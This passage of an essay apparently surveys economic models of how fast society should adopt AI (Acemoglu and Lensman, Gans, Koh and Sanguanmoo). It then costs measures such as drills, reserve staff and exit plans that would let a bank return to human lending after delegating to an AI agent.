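The figures for starting with a tenth rest on the optimistic assumption that a small trial reveals every flaw. They still show what economists disagree about when they discuss how fast society should adopt AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone brings knowledge. Each part of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology only if

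gain this year > μ · λ · η · loss if stuck

Here μ is the probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't go back. In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so a year's gain must exceed 0.5 percent of the possible loss. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. After 20 such years, μ is about 8 percent and the gain needs to exceed only about 0.2 percent of the loss.

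The best course is to adopt the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up later. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and a short delay matters little compared with such large future gains. This holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces.

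Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt AI too quickly, as the bank does when its errors harm its customers. They may also adopt dangerous uses before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on each sector's use of AI could correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector. A simpler rule would keep AI out of the most dangerous uses until the risk looked low and let firms decide for themselves about other uses.

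The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate a model and are not a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman based the model's inputs partly on surveys and forecasts. They also concede that adopting AI early in a few places might help people learn about its dangers.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, bases a reply on that possibility. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI, so nobody learns about harms without adoption. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without real-world use of the technology, and examines how each kind of learning changes the best rate of early adoption.

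| | People can undo adoption | People can't undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **They learn by using AI** | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| **They learn in the lab** | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything more. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and people value the later period at 90 percent of the earlier one. Without learning, they should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If they can learn from using it and then stop, they should accept a chance of up to about 39 percent. (Gans's 2024 manuscript has a sign error in the formula for this limit, so this figure comes from its payoff equation.)

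The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. The bank can measure the software's error rate by running it on old applications, but that test won't show whether officers will stop reading files or trainees will stop applying. Gans makes the same point about education and social media, where a test might miss how people change their behaviour once everyone uses a product.

But Gans's model also assumes that people discover a harm in time for the next decision. If loss of skill takes ten years to show, rapid adoption mainly means that more banks depend on the software by then. A slow trial at a few banks would reveal the same problem while the others could still avoid it. When control is lost gradually, Gans's argument therefore supports long, closely watched trials more than it supports rapid adoption.

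Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a firm may have scaled up a technology by each date, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. For example, the regulator might let the bank's agent handle at most 10 percent of loans in the first year and, if those loans look sound, 30 percent in the second. A firm may always go more slowly. The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm has learned privately, because in their model a firm that stays below the cap is being cautious for a reason that also benefits society.

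They prove that, within their model, such a cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours its own gains over society's losses. It is also the only policy of this kind that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. But the proof assumes that firms can't scale the technology back. If they can, a strict cap gives up benefits in return for less protection.

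### Keeping the way back open

If the bank in the earlier example could delegate everything now and still return to human lending, it would collect the first $3 million and avoid the later loss, for an expected value of $8 million. That is $3 million more than its best choice when delegation can't be reversed, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $3 million for measures that would keep it reversible.

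A drill is probably the cheapest of these measures. The bank could switch off the agent for one day each quarter and have officers handle whatever arrived. If four of them could judge files, they would get through 160 of the day's 400 applications, and the other 240 firms would have to wait. The directors would learn that the bank could handle 40 percent of its applications without AI, and later drills would show whether that figure was falling. A single day would not show whether the bank could cope for six months. Aviation has a milder version of the drill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

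Retaining enough people to take over costs far more. Ten officers on $60,000 a year cost $600,000, or 30 percent of what the agent saves. Suppose they keep the cost of going back at $1 million however long the bank has used the agent. If the bank discovers after four years that the software is flawed, going back leaves it $4 million better off over the next five years, whereas a bank without the reserve would be stuck with the flawed software. By then the officers have cost $2.4 million, so the reserve pays for itself only if the chance of such a discovery is above 60 percent. If the officers spend half their time on work the bank would have paid for anyway, such as checking samples of the agent's loans, the break-even chance falls to 30 percent.

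The bank could also reserve a random tenth of applications for people to decide, which would be 40 files a day, or eight hours' work. Ten officers with other duties could each take four files to stay in practice, though nobody has established whether four a day would be enough. If people judge worse than the software, the added errors would matter more than the officers' pay. If officers get 3 percent of files wrong and the software 1 percent, the rule would add about 200 errors in a working year, including some bakers' applications wrongly refused.

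Moon and Boudreaux suggest that minimum levels of human participation should vary by field, depending on how much legitimacy and reversibility each needs. They propose testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. To pass, the organisation would need to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and the arrangements through which people deliberate. The summary of their RAND report gives no costs or pass mark. The bank could start its test with the results of its drills, an annual estimate of what rebuilding would cost, and a written statement of who may order a return to human lending. If the estimate rose from $1 million to $4 million in two years, the directors would have a warning while they could still act on it.

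Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European banks to have tested exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. A bank can meet this requirement by planning to switch to another supplier's software, so even a bank with an excellent plan may have no staff who can judge a loan. Regulators could ask for plans that cover both changing suppliers and keeping staff who can make these decisions.

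When a bank needs to cut costs, the money for any of these measures is easy to cut because they help only if something goes wrong. Sahoo proposes that governments protect such budgets in their constitutions, so that only a supermajority could change them, and openly accepts the waste. A bank would have trouble protecting its budget if its rivals spent nothing, but a regulator could help by requiring every bank to hold the same reserve.

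An organisation can bring back a skill it has dropped, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Naval Academy stopped teaching it in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless, and resumed in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the Navy did not have to rediscover anything, and midshipmen needed only a few hours to learn the basics. The Navy also kept using satellites, had no competitors to undercut it, and could order officers to learn. But a bank that wanted its underwriters back would need years to train them and would have to keep its customers in the meantime.
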